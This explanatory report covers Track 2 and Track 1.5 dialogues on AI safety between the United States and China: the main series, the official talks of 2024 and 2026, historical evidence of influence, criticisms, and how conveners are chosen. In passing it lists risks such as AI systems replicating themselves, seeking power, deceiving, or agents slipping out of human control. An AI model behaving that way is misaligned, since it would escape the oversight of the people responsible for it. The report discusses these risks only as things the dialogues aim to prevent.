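# How to structure Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between the United States and China

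## What are Track 2 dialogues, and which ones deal with AI safety between the United States and China?

A Track 2 dialogue is an unofficial meeting at which people from rival countries discuss a problem that their governments find hard to discuss. The participants are researchers, former officials, retired officers or company staff who hold no government office and speak for themselves, so nothing they say commits anyone. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines Track 2 as unofficial dialogue between non-state actors from different countries, meant to build relationships and solve problems. Think tanks and universities often run the meetings, which have long covered nuclear disarmament and climate change and have taken up AI fairly recently. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's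 Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have discussed AI since 2019. Sun and Liu, who both work at CISS, count that series among the earlier ones in the field (*Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*, 2024).

### Who sits in the room

The track numbers classify meetings by who attends and in what capacity. Track 1 talks are between governments. Ministers, diplomats or military officers attend because of the posts they hold, and they can make promises on their governments' behalf. Track 2 (also written "Track II" or "Track Two") excludes serving officials. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials take part alongside people who hold no office. The US-China Political Dialogue in Beijing on 12 November 2026, which did not concern AI, looks like a recent example of Track 1.5. According to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to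 host Trump* (2026), the American side came from political parties, business and strategic circles, while the Chinese side included government agencies and local governments as well as think tanks and universities.

Real meetings don't fit these categories well. Direct talks between the two militaries stopped in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council (the White House's foreign-policy staff), recalls that "we" used Track 2 dialogues to float ideas about how military talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, and then took the matter back into formal channels. In 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

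Beran did not say who carried the ideas into the room. If a serving official did, the meeting was really Track 1.5. If a retired one did, it was Track 2 in form, and a government was still testing a proposal there that it could later disown. (She has since become incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several Track 2 series of its own.)

Scholars also use the term loosely. Siddiqui and colleagues list Henry Kissinger's 2023 conversations with Xi under Track II diplomacy, although Xi was a serving head of state. For someone drawing up a guest list, it is more useful to know whether each guest holds office, and whether anyone in office sent them with a message, than to know the track number.

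### What "AI safety" covers

AI safety here means preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that follows AI safety policy, points out in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that the usual Chinese expression, 人工智能安全, covers both "safety" and "security". It uses "safety" for harm that AI systems may do to the world and "security" for attacks on the systems, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A Chinese participant who proposes a session on 安全 may therefore mean data protection, while an American participant prepares to discuss loss of control. Some topics, such as the use of a powerful model to carry out cyberattacks, belong under both words.

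To address this problem, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). Washington's choice of words has since added another difficulty. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed in 2025 that the second Trump administration avoided the word "safety", and by autumn 2026 its officials were saying "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI".

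The most concrete list of what counts as a safety problem comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series led by computer scientists. Its Beijing statement of March 2024 named five things AI systems should never do: replicate themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive. Two and a half years later, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (2026), AFP's preview of the official talks, published in The Straits Times, listed similar dangers, including infrastructure hacking, bioweapons and AI agents (systems that do tasks online by themselves) slipping out of control.

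Sources differ on how far the two countries share these worries. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 44 government and company documents from both countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. KPBS describes less agreement at the official level, with the United States concerned about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, and China about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. These accounts can both be true, because policy documents show what a government or company is willing to write down about a risk but give little indication of which risk it would raise first in a meeting. The documents also date from April 2024 or earlier, before the change of administration in Washington.

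Talks on military AI have a different agenda, which covers autonomous weapons, AI in command systems and, above all, nuclear launch decisions. *The State of AI Safety in China* excludes lethal autonomous weapons from its scope for this reason. It is harder to keep safety and military topics apart in an actual meeting. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warned in May 2026 that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, which would turn an accident into a military problem within minutes. In the same week, her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed both a wider international commitment to human control of nuclear weapons and joint assessment of civilian risks such as runaway agents and terrorist misuse. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) summarises both experts' views. Both work at the same institute,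 the one that partners with Brookings, and an organiser who wants to discuss only safety will probably end up inviting people who work mainly on security.

Dialogues on the digital economy cover commercial issues such as data, technical standards, intellectual property, and access to chips and markets. They touch on safety when one country sees the other's precautions as trade barriers. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai made the Chinese version of this complaint in May 2026. She favours cooperation on a limited set of high-risk issues, including loss of control and incident reporting, but warned against using "AI security" as an all-purpose reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security matters. An American delegation that defines safety broadly to be inclusive may hear that objection.

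### The main series

The table lists the series that matter most for AI safety, along with related series that share their subject or participants. "By" before a year means the series was already running that year and may have started earlier.

| Series | Conveners | First meeting | Subject | Core participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Brookings Institution; Tsinghua CISS | October 2019 | AI and security; shared terminology | Foreign-policy and security experts |
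| INHR–CACDA | INHR, a non-governmental organisation; China Arms Control and Disarmament Association | By 2024 | AI, with biology added in 2024 | Arms-control and AI specialists |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | AI scientists, among them Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin | October 2023 | Extreme risks from the most advanced AI | Scientists, with some policy experts and company staff |
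| Digital economy dialogue | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | By 2026 | Digital economy, with AI as one topic | Business and policy experts |
| AI-Bio Forum | Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit | April 2024 | Where AI and biological security meet | AI and biosecurity experts |
| Economics dialogue | Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank | By 2026 | Economics, including AI | Economic-policy and China specialists |

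Only some of these dialogues are strictly two-sided. Canadian computer scientists, for example, help lead the International Dialogues. The dialogues also differ in whether they produce a public consensus. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy who attended several Track 2 discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing in summer 2026, told KPBS that people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach one. The International Dialogues, however, publish joint statements, which suit scientists who want to sign a warning better than they suit former diplomats.

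The best attempt to count these dialogues is Concordia AI's database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries. In spring 2024, it listed 8 AI-focused dialogues held since 2022. Of these, 2 dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities. *The State of AI Safety in China* compares these numbers with the 40 or more dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone.

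That comparison gives a rough sense of scale but not a percentage, because the 8 include dialogues with any Western country and the 40 do not. One of the 2 frontier-safety dialogues was the International Dialogues, which had Canadian leadership, so in spring 2024 at most one series was both strictly between Americans and Chinese and mainly about frontier AI safety. The rest of the discussion took place in meetings with some other main purpose, mostly among foreign-policy and military experts.

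Concordia AI is also an advocate. The same publication proposes ways of working with China on AI governance, which gives the organisation some reason to point out gaps. Still, others seem to have noticed the same gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative opened its forum in April 2024, and INHR added biology to its AI series that year. Concordia AI calls these the first China-Western discussions of how AI affects biological security. With those additions and the meetings Sacks describes, the figure of 8 is now a minimum.

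### The official talks alongside

These dialogues run alongside a Track 1 process that has started, stopped and started again. In November 2023 Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Sun and Liu recount that Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, met in Bangkok in January 2024 and agreed to hold the first session that spring. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the American one included the director of the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

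The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and that he expected talks within four to eight weeks.

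They took four months to begin. On 20 September Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its last line. China's commerce ministry presented this as the two sides' first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva, outside that mechanism. Finance and trade officials now handle AI safety for both countries, so people who know that world, many of them veterans of economic dialogues, are more useful in a Track 2 meeting than they were in 2024.

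Xi's state visit to the United States followed within days. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The American statement added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry's version uses "AI".

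Neither announcement explained what an incident is. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder whom AFP quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether it means a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer the call on each side. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media commentary account, suggested tasks for the November talks in its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026). The first is to agree what counts as a major risk, and the second is to settle which incidents each side must report, how fast and in what detail. The account says it drew on conversations with core participants in US-China Track 2 dialogues, among others. At a Brookings event on 6 October, Kyle Chan, a fellow there, proposed that the two sides start by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports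 his view that an official dialogue matters even if it has little substance at first, because it gives people on the Chinese side permission to talk.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). In November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a Track 2 convener, that the new dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. AFP quotes the same words.

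Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. So far, the military understanding rests on Bessent's account alone, so it is less firmly established than the 2024 nuclear agreement.

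That summit was separate from the AI dialogue. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the dialogue and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. Three days before that date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the dialogue as due in November. UDN's report is the only source for the exact date, and there is no confirmation that the delegations met.

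## How can an unofficial meeting affect what governments do, and does it?

A Track 2 meeting changes what a government does only if something from the meeting reaches a person who can act on it, a process scholars call transfer. Transfer usually involves ideas and information, but it sometimes involves people. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) points out that participants sometimes move into official diplomacy.

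Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran private workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s, described three forms of transfer, or ways an unofficial dialogue can affect official negotiations. A dialogue can prepare people who may later take part in the negotiations. It can supply specific proposals for a negotiation, or for a discussion about whether to negotiate. It can also help create a political climate in which negotiating becomes possible. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* quotes these three forms from the scholar Peter Jones's book on Track 2. Many of Kelman's participants later became official negotiators, and observers widely credit his workshops with preparing the ground for the Oslo Accords.

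Founders Pledge, a non-profit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has an interest in the question because it made or advised on grants to both the Brookings and the INHR-CACDA dialogues. Its analysis is still useful because it tries to explain what "building trust" means in practice. The analysis draws on published history and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, though its author acknowledges having only partly tested its theories.

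### From the meeting room to the ministry

Governments act on estimates of a rival's abilities and intentions, and these estimates are often wrong. If Washington mistakes a defensive Chinese programme for a hostile one and expands its own, Beijing has more reason to think the United States is hostile. Both countries end up less secure, although neither planned an attack. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. According to the Soviet defector Ken Alibek, something similar happened with biological weapons. After the Nixon administration renounced them, Soviet officials took continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of a hidden offensive programme, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this, but nobody can know.

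A dialogue can correct an estimate only if a participant learns something true and briefs someone at home, who believes it after comparing it with other evidence. Even if the other side isn't honest, a participant can learn a good deal from who turns up, who defers to whom, and whether the others listen to an eminent scientist who cares about safety. Explicit assurances are harder to use, because delegates can give them whether or not they are true. At a US-China nuclear dialogue run by Pacific Forum, an American research institute, for example, Chinese delegates said that China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan. Satellites can help check claims about missiles but not claims about software, although the chips and data centres behind a large AI system do leave traces.

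Dialogues can also do technical work that officials will need later, which Founders Pledge calls a "diplomatic subsidy". In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, explains that people in government have no time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes one series that does this work, almost certainly INHR-CACDA, judging by Founders Pledge's list of grants. Participants began with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. By May 2024 the Americans hoped to finish standards for testing military AI, including what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators in, so each needs another way to know that the other has found the fault and will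 keep the weapon out of service until it is fixed. Retired ambassadors could not write that standard without people who have tested such systems.

An official may instead want to try out an idea without taking responsibility for it. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees described these "trial balloons": officials suggest that participants float an idea, and raise it formally only if the other side seems interested. Edelman says governments have "total deniability" over what comes out of Track 2. But deniability also makes it hard for the other side to tell an authorised suggestion from a participant's own idea. George Shultz, in *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls that he was wary of Track 2 when he was US secretary of state, and that he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some initiative. The messenger,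 often a former official, therefore has to be someone the other side believes.

The best-known story of a participant who later entered government comes from the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. Henry Kissinger attended several meetings in the 1960s. Through Pugwash he was invited to Prague, where in 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, a Czechoslovak with intelligence connections, told him that Moscow feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and helped bring about that rapprochement. Founders Pledge, which takes the story from the historian Niall Ferguson, doubts that the rapprochement depended on Pugwash. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese forces were fighting on their border, and any national security adviser might have seen the opportunity.

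The value of unofficial contact is easier to see when official talks break off. When China broke off military talks in 2022, it also suspended talks on law enforcement and climate, recalls Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary called on the crisis phone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. People who know each other from a dialogue can still exchange messages at such times. Dialogues can also provide continuity when administrations change, because officials who lose their posts can join one and keep working on the problem.

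Founders Pledge thinks the strongest route to influence is making officials notice a problem they have had no time to consider. It relies on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that Pugwash scientists had real influence in Moscow because power there was so centralised. Once the general secretary liked an idea, even strong opponents in the military and industry could lose. China also has a general secretary and a Politburo, but Founders Pledge calls the comparison a major uncertainty. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate essay written after the Geneva talks of May 2024, gives one reason for doubt when it says that few Chinese experts now dare to contradict national policy. If they won't repeat what they hear in a dialogue, it may never reach the leadership.

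Choosing whom to invite therefore involves a tradeoff between access to government and independence, which Vignard, Jones and colleagues (2008) discuss as the "autonomy dilemma" in *Arms Control in the Middle East*. A dialogue close to government can get its ideas to policymakers more easily but tends to avoid the subjects the government avoids, while a more independent one can discuss anything but has less immediate effect. Founders Pledge leans towards access and advises donors not to fund dialogues that have no connection to policymaking.

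### Pugwash and the black boxes

People most often cite the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water as proof that Track 2 works. Negotiators had been stuck on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union objected. Pugwash participants instead proposed "black boxes", sealed seismic detectors that needed no foreign crew. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The governments never used the boxes, but Founders Pledge says the proposal helped move the talks.

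The record of offers makes that claim look weaker. In 1960 Moscow offered three on-site inspections, against an American figure of 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961 it withdrew the offer and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By January 1963 it was again offering three a year, and the Americans soon came down to seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published that March, lists the black boxes and these concessions as reasons a settlement had seemed possible. The talks then stalled again over the number of inspections. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, explains that the treaty still permitted underground tests because the two sides never agreed on a number.

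So the treaty left out the problem that the boxes were meant to solve. The boxes may help explain why Moscow accepted inspections again after 1961, but Moscow was only returning to its old offer. They may also have kept the governments talking when they might otherwise have given up, which would matter a lot but is hard to prove. Wiesner and Seaborg were in office and saw the American side of the talks, but neither could see what changed Soviet officials' minds.

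There are plenty of other possible causes:

- In ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' recollections, an American official named Akalovsky remembers big demonstrations, especially in England, and pressure to stop at least the atmospheric tests. The treaty did stop those.
- Governments had a technical channel of their own. An official conference of experts studied seismic detection in Geneva in the summer of 1958, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.
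- The Cuban missile crisis came shortly before the final negotiations, and in June 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed in secret messages to hold high-level talks in Moscow.
- Allen Pietrobon (2016) stresses the part played by Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who twice went to Khrushchev as Kennedy's emissary. Cousins was an unofficial channel too, but a president sent him, and he needed no conference.

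Soviet records could settle much of this. The strongest evidence would be a memorandum showing that Khrushchev's advisers learned of the boxes through Pugwash and that the boxes led him to restore the inspection offer. Such evidence is hard to find. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles. People also credit Pugwash with influencing the SALT talks, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and possibly the Biological Weapons Convention. Founders Pledge warns that self-promotion makes some claims of this kind hard to evaluate, but it finds strong evidence that Pugwash was a major forum in the run-up to the test ban. The evidence gives less support to the stronger claim that Pugwash caused the treaty.

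### What Americans say about the dialogues with China

For the US-China dialogues, the evidence is mostly testimony from Americans who were involved. Sarah Beran's account is among the better pieces because she was in government at the time and describes a specific sequence, in which terms for renewed military talks were floated in Track 2 and then moved into formal channels. But she is about to lead an organization that convenes such dialogues. Since a formal negotiation followed, Track 2 may also have saved time without changing the result. The approaching Biden-Xi summit in November 2023 gave both sides a separate reason to settle what they could. It would help to compare the terms floated in Track 2 with those the governments agreed, and to hear from a Chinese official when Beijing first learned of the floated terms.

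Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a US-China dialogue on military AI around 2020. He told KPBS that the presidents' 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track 2. Shanahan could not fully know what would have happened without that dialogue. Each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and promising to do so was easy if neither planned otherwise. Kimmel also recalls that the two governments took up nuclear command and control themselves in 2024. Dated drafts would be the best evidence. If the presidents' wording appears in a Track 2 paper before it appears in any official one, it probably came from Track 2, though the agreement might still have been possible without the dialogue.

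An unnamed former official in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven items for the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023 without Track 2, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. This is plausible, but Biden had signed an executive order on AI the month before, and China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative the same year, so AI could have reached a summit with little help from Track 2.

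The official session that followed in Geneva is evidence against the dialogues' effectiveness, or at least their reach. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls it "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. By then, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years. Either its work did not reach the people who planned the session or they did not use it.

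A less famous episode from 2020 may be the best evidence that unofficial meetings can affect what governments do. Some in the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea as an "October surprise". A former policymaker at the US Defense Department told Founders Pledge that worried Chinese officials sent signals through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The signals reached the Pentagon, whose leaders then used the official telephone link to say that no attack was coming. General Mark Milley reportedly promised his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack.

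This account covers every step that transfer requires, including an official acting on the message. But it depends on one anonymous source, and American intelligence could have detected the same fear without any dialogue. Pentagon records of what prompted the calls would show whether the dialogue or intelligence provided the first warning.

### A statistical estimate

Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, compared official mediation, unofficial mediation and combinations of the two across many conflicts. Official mediators tended to do better than unofficial ones when each worked alone, because they have more leverage and resources, but combined efforts could do better still. Founders Pledge reports that combined efforts outperformed official mediation alone by a factor of about 1.2. If that is a ratio of success rates, official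 mediation that worked in 40 conflicts out of 100 would work in 48 with unofficial help.

Selection effects make it hard to tell whether an additional track causes success. Milder disputes may attract mediators more easily, and organisers may choose conflicts where they expect to succeed. Governments that badly want a settlement may also accept every kind of help on offer. Their wish to settle would then produce both the additional track and the success, making the track look more effective than it was.

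Conflicts with mediation are not a random sample, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model. The model first estimates how likely each conflict was to receive mediation, then uses that estimate to adjust the comparison of outcomes among the mediated conflicts. This helps account for why some conflicts get mediators. But the 1.2 comes from comparing mediated conflicts with and without an unofficial track, and the model doesn't by itself explain why only some had one. A better test would look for cases in which the unofficial track started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the dispute, such as the end of a grant.

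Even a sound estimate would be weak evidence about AI safety dialogues, because Böhmelt studied third parties who step into a conflict between others, whereas the two sides in a US-China AI dialogue usually talk directly and have no war to end. More tracks may not always help. *Disaggregating Mediations*, an article on coalitions of mediators, argues that a coalition's effectiveness rises with its size up to a point and then falls.

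### The case against dialogue

Critics of China in Washington worry that talks let Beijing stall. Kimmel, who favours talking, explains their reasoning that nothing changes while negotiations drag on, and that in some fields this is almost certainly what China wants. He adds that both governments may like to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue gives them something to announce, makes them look responsible and can hold off binding rules. But he argues that some risks, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, threaten both countries, so cooperating on those is worthwhile even if talks on other subjects make no progress.

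The objection is stronger against official talks than against Track 2, because an unofficial meeting gives neither government a reason to hold back a policy. Track 2 talks were under way in September 2026, but they don't seem to have held back the Trump administration, which that month accused Chinese companies of stealing from American AI models and threatened sanctions, according to KPBS.

Kimmel also takes seriously the complaint that shared words can hide different meanings. When Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he may have meant protecting users or protecting China's own technology and national security. Long dialogues can at least expose such differences. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the two sides talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. Using numbers also helped. The unnamed former official remembers a Chinese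 official, who may have been joking, proposing a "75% safety level", and the Americans asking whether he really found a 25% risk of an accident acceptable. Both sides could have signed a statement that AI weapons must be safe without discovering how much risk the other would accept. The complaint is therefore a good reason to distrust early joint statements and to spend a year on definitions.

Intelligence services take an interest in these meetings. An unnamed former official told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. The official isn't bothered by this, because the Americans want their information to reach the Chinese government and it gets there faster through Chinese intelligence. That is a fair argument when the information is reassurance about intentions, but it doesn't address the risks of disinformation,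 such as exaggerated claims about a country's military AI, or of losing technical knowledge.

Sharing technical knowledge is a particular problem with AI, because some safety methods also make models more useful. Founders Pledge gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Organisers can put some topics off limits, ask for evidence and debrief participants about which claims to believe. Organisers of different dialogues could catch more false claims by comparing what they hear, but so far they do little of this.

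The hardest objection to answer comes from Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He told KPBS that Track 2 needs some support from both governments. He said it can gain time and prepare for new official contacts, but can't make up for a lack of leadership. Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the dialogues less than its predecessors did.

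In the Middle East, unofficial talks on regional arms control continued long after the official ones stalled in 1995. Thirteen years later, Vignard and colleagues listed nine active projects and saw no sign that the official process would restart. Jones wrote that the projects had produced a group of regional experts who knew the issues, but that it wasn't clear whether their ideas had entered mainstream debate. He had led one of the region's earlier projects and was working on another, so he had no reason to play down their success.

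Something similar happened with AI on a smaller scale. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, many of them active in the two years when Washington and Beijing held no official AI talks. The official talks resumed because Trump and Xi agreed to them, and former negotiators Kimmel polled still expected progress on very few topics.

Supporters reply that Track 2 was never meant to replace political will. They say a dialogue prepares proposals for what Canadian Government Executive calls "ripe" moments, the rare times when officials are looking for new approaches. Project Syndicate gives fentanyl as an example. Biden raised it with Xi, the leaders reached a political agreement, and then Track 2 talks and law-enforcement cooperation together began to produce results. The AI dialogues may now have such a moment, since the two governments have agreed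 to open a channel for AI incidents but have not defined an incident. If the eventual rules resemble the post-accident standards that the Thailand group was drafting in 2024, that will be better evidence that ideas from the dialogues reach governments than anything participants have offered so far.

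## Who should convene the dialogue, and who should pay?

The convener draws up the guest list, settles the agenda and answers for the meeting if something goes wrong. People who know nothing else about a dialogue will judge it by who convened it and who paid for it. The conveners of AI dialogues between China and Western countries have mostly been pairs of institutions, professional mediators with a local partner, or networks of scientists.

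### A pair of institutions

In the Brookings-Tsinghua series, each institution brings its own team. The teams had met nine times by February 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Because the two hosts are equal, neither can easily put a subject on the agenda unless the other agrees. The teams' glossary of AI terms shows one way to handle this. They compared the definitions of "autonomy" that their own governments' agencies had published instead of negotiating a common one, so they could see where the two governments differed without either team having to concede anything.

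Each institution also gets indirect access to the other's government through the partnership. Tsinghua CISS does research for China's ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, according to the profile in its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The link to the finance ministry may be more useful now that economic officials run the official AI dialogue. But a ministry that commissions research doesn't have to act on it, and Brookings can't easily check how much influence its partner has.

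This arrangement includes no neutral participant whose job is to point out when the two teams misunderstand each other. And if one institution falls out of favour with its own government, which can happen on the American side at any election, the other can't do much to help. Founders Pledge sees a slight liberal bias in some Track 2 dialogues and thinks American conveners who can attract both Democrats and Republicans are especially valuable.

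### A mediator with a partner

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), founded in 1999 and based in Geneva, mediates in armed conflicts and has worked in China since 2008. In 2024 and 2025, HD and Tsinghua CISS hosted four dialogues between Chinese and European experts on AI and international security. The participants came from think tanks, universities, technology companies and international organisations. A mediator suits such a group because no single national institute could convene the meeting on behalf of all of Europe's governments.

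Participants first sorted the risks into categories, then worked through two scenarios. In one, a military system that advises commanders misidentifies civilian ships, and the agencies and countries involved have no standard way to communicate about it. The other concerned AI-enabled weapons in a war zone, and whether the system, its operators or the people overseeing them are responsible for unintended harm. The published descriptions name no countries, which may have helped participants criticise the militaries in the scenarios more freely than they would real ones. The series ended with proposals for confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about technical faults.

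HD brings contacts and long experience of difficult conversations, but it has no government of its own to brief. This may limit its effect on policy. The hosts recommend that officials from defence and foreign-policy institutions observe future rounds so that the results have more influence. HD's co-host was Chinese, so a US-China version would probably need an American partner too, and three institutions would then have to agree on every participant. This three-way arrangement is worth the trouble mainly when the American and Chinese institutions can't agree on who should chair the meetings.

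Tsinghua CISS is the Chinese partner in both series, so it is hard to say how much the way each was convened contributed to its results. Trouble at CISS could also stop both.

### A network of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety depend on the reputations of the scientists who lead them. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and people may answer their invitation when they would ignore one from a think tank. The scientists can also shape the guest list and agenda without waiting for two national institutions to agree. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit that Founders Pledge recommends to donors, is the umbrella organisation for the series.

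Dialogues convened by scientists are the strongest technically, but their access to government depends on who there happens to listen to the scientists. Scientists may also invite people who already agree with them. Founders Pledge warns that Track 2 can raise one group of experts above the rest of its field. Participants who all fear losing control of AI will agree on a statement quickly, and a sceptical official can dismiss it for that reason.

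### Being fair without being neutral

Shultz calls the role of convener and facilitator crucial and often misunderstood. Facilitators can have opinions, though a common misunderstanding is that they must not. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) reports that Peter Jones, the Track 2 scholar, recommends being impartial but not neutral. This means treating the participants fairly without having to avoid taking a position on the problem under discussion. Jones thinks facilitators with a strong view should express it.

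Professional rules for mediators can be stricter. Wolters Kluwer's *Reflections On Neutrality* quotes a set of rules that requires mediators to be both impartial and neutral, and to disclose anything that may affect their independence, which means having no personal or business link to one of the parties.

An AI safety convener could hardly meet that standard, because someone who organises a meeting on preventing loss of control already thinks that loss of control would be bad. Paired institutions aren't independent either, since each has ties to one side, and the arrangement relies on those ties balancing out. They can still be impartial, for example by giving both delegations the same notice of the agenda, time to speak and right to object to the readout. Guest and colleagues add that facilitators should explain their motives at the start, because participants who discover them later may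 stop trusting the facilitators.

People can also disagree about what impartiality means. In Duke University's *Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy*, Jones points out that a human rights advocate understands it as applying human rights norms, most of which exist to protect the weak from the strong, while people who work in conflict resolution mean something quite different. American export controls on chips could cause a similar dispute in an AI dialogue. A Chinese participant may think that leaving them off the agenda favours Washington, while an American may think that including them favours Beijing. Asking both delegations before fixing the agenda is safer than assuming that either choice is fair.

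A convener needs access to policymakers as well as fairness. Founders Pledge advises donors to check a convener's claims with people who know the relevant policy circles. A donor could start by asking who came to the last meeting and whom they briefed afterwards. Technical competence matters most during the sessions, when facilitators may need to supply research findings that some participants don't know. Keeping the same staff for years also helps, because participants trust people they have met more readily than an organization they know only by name.

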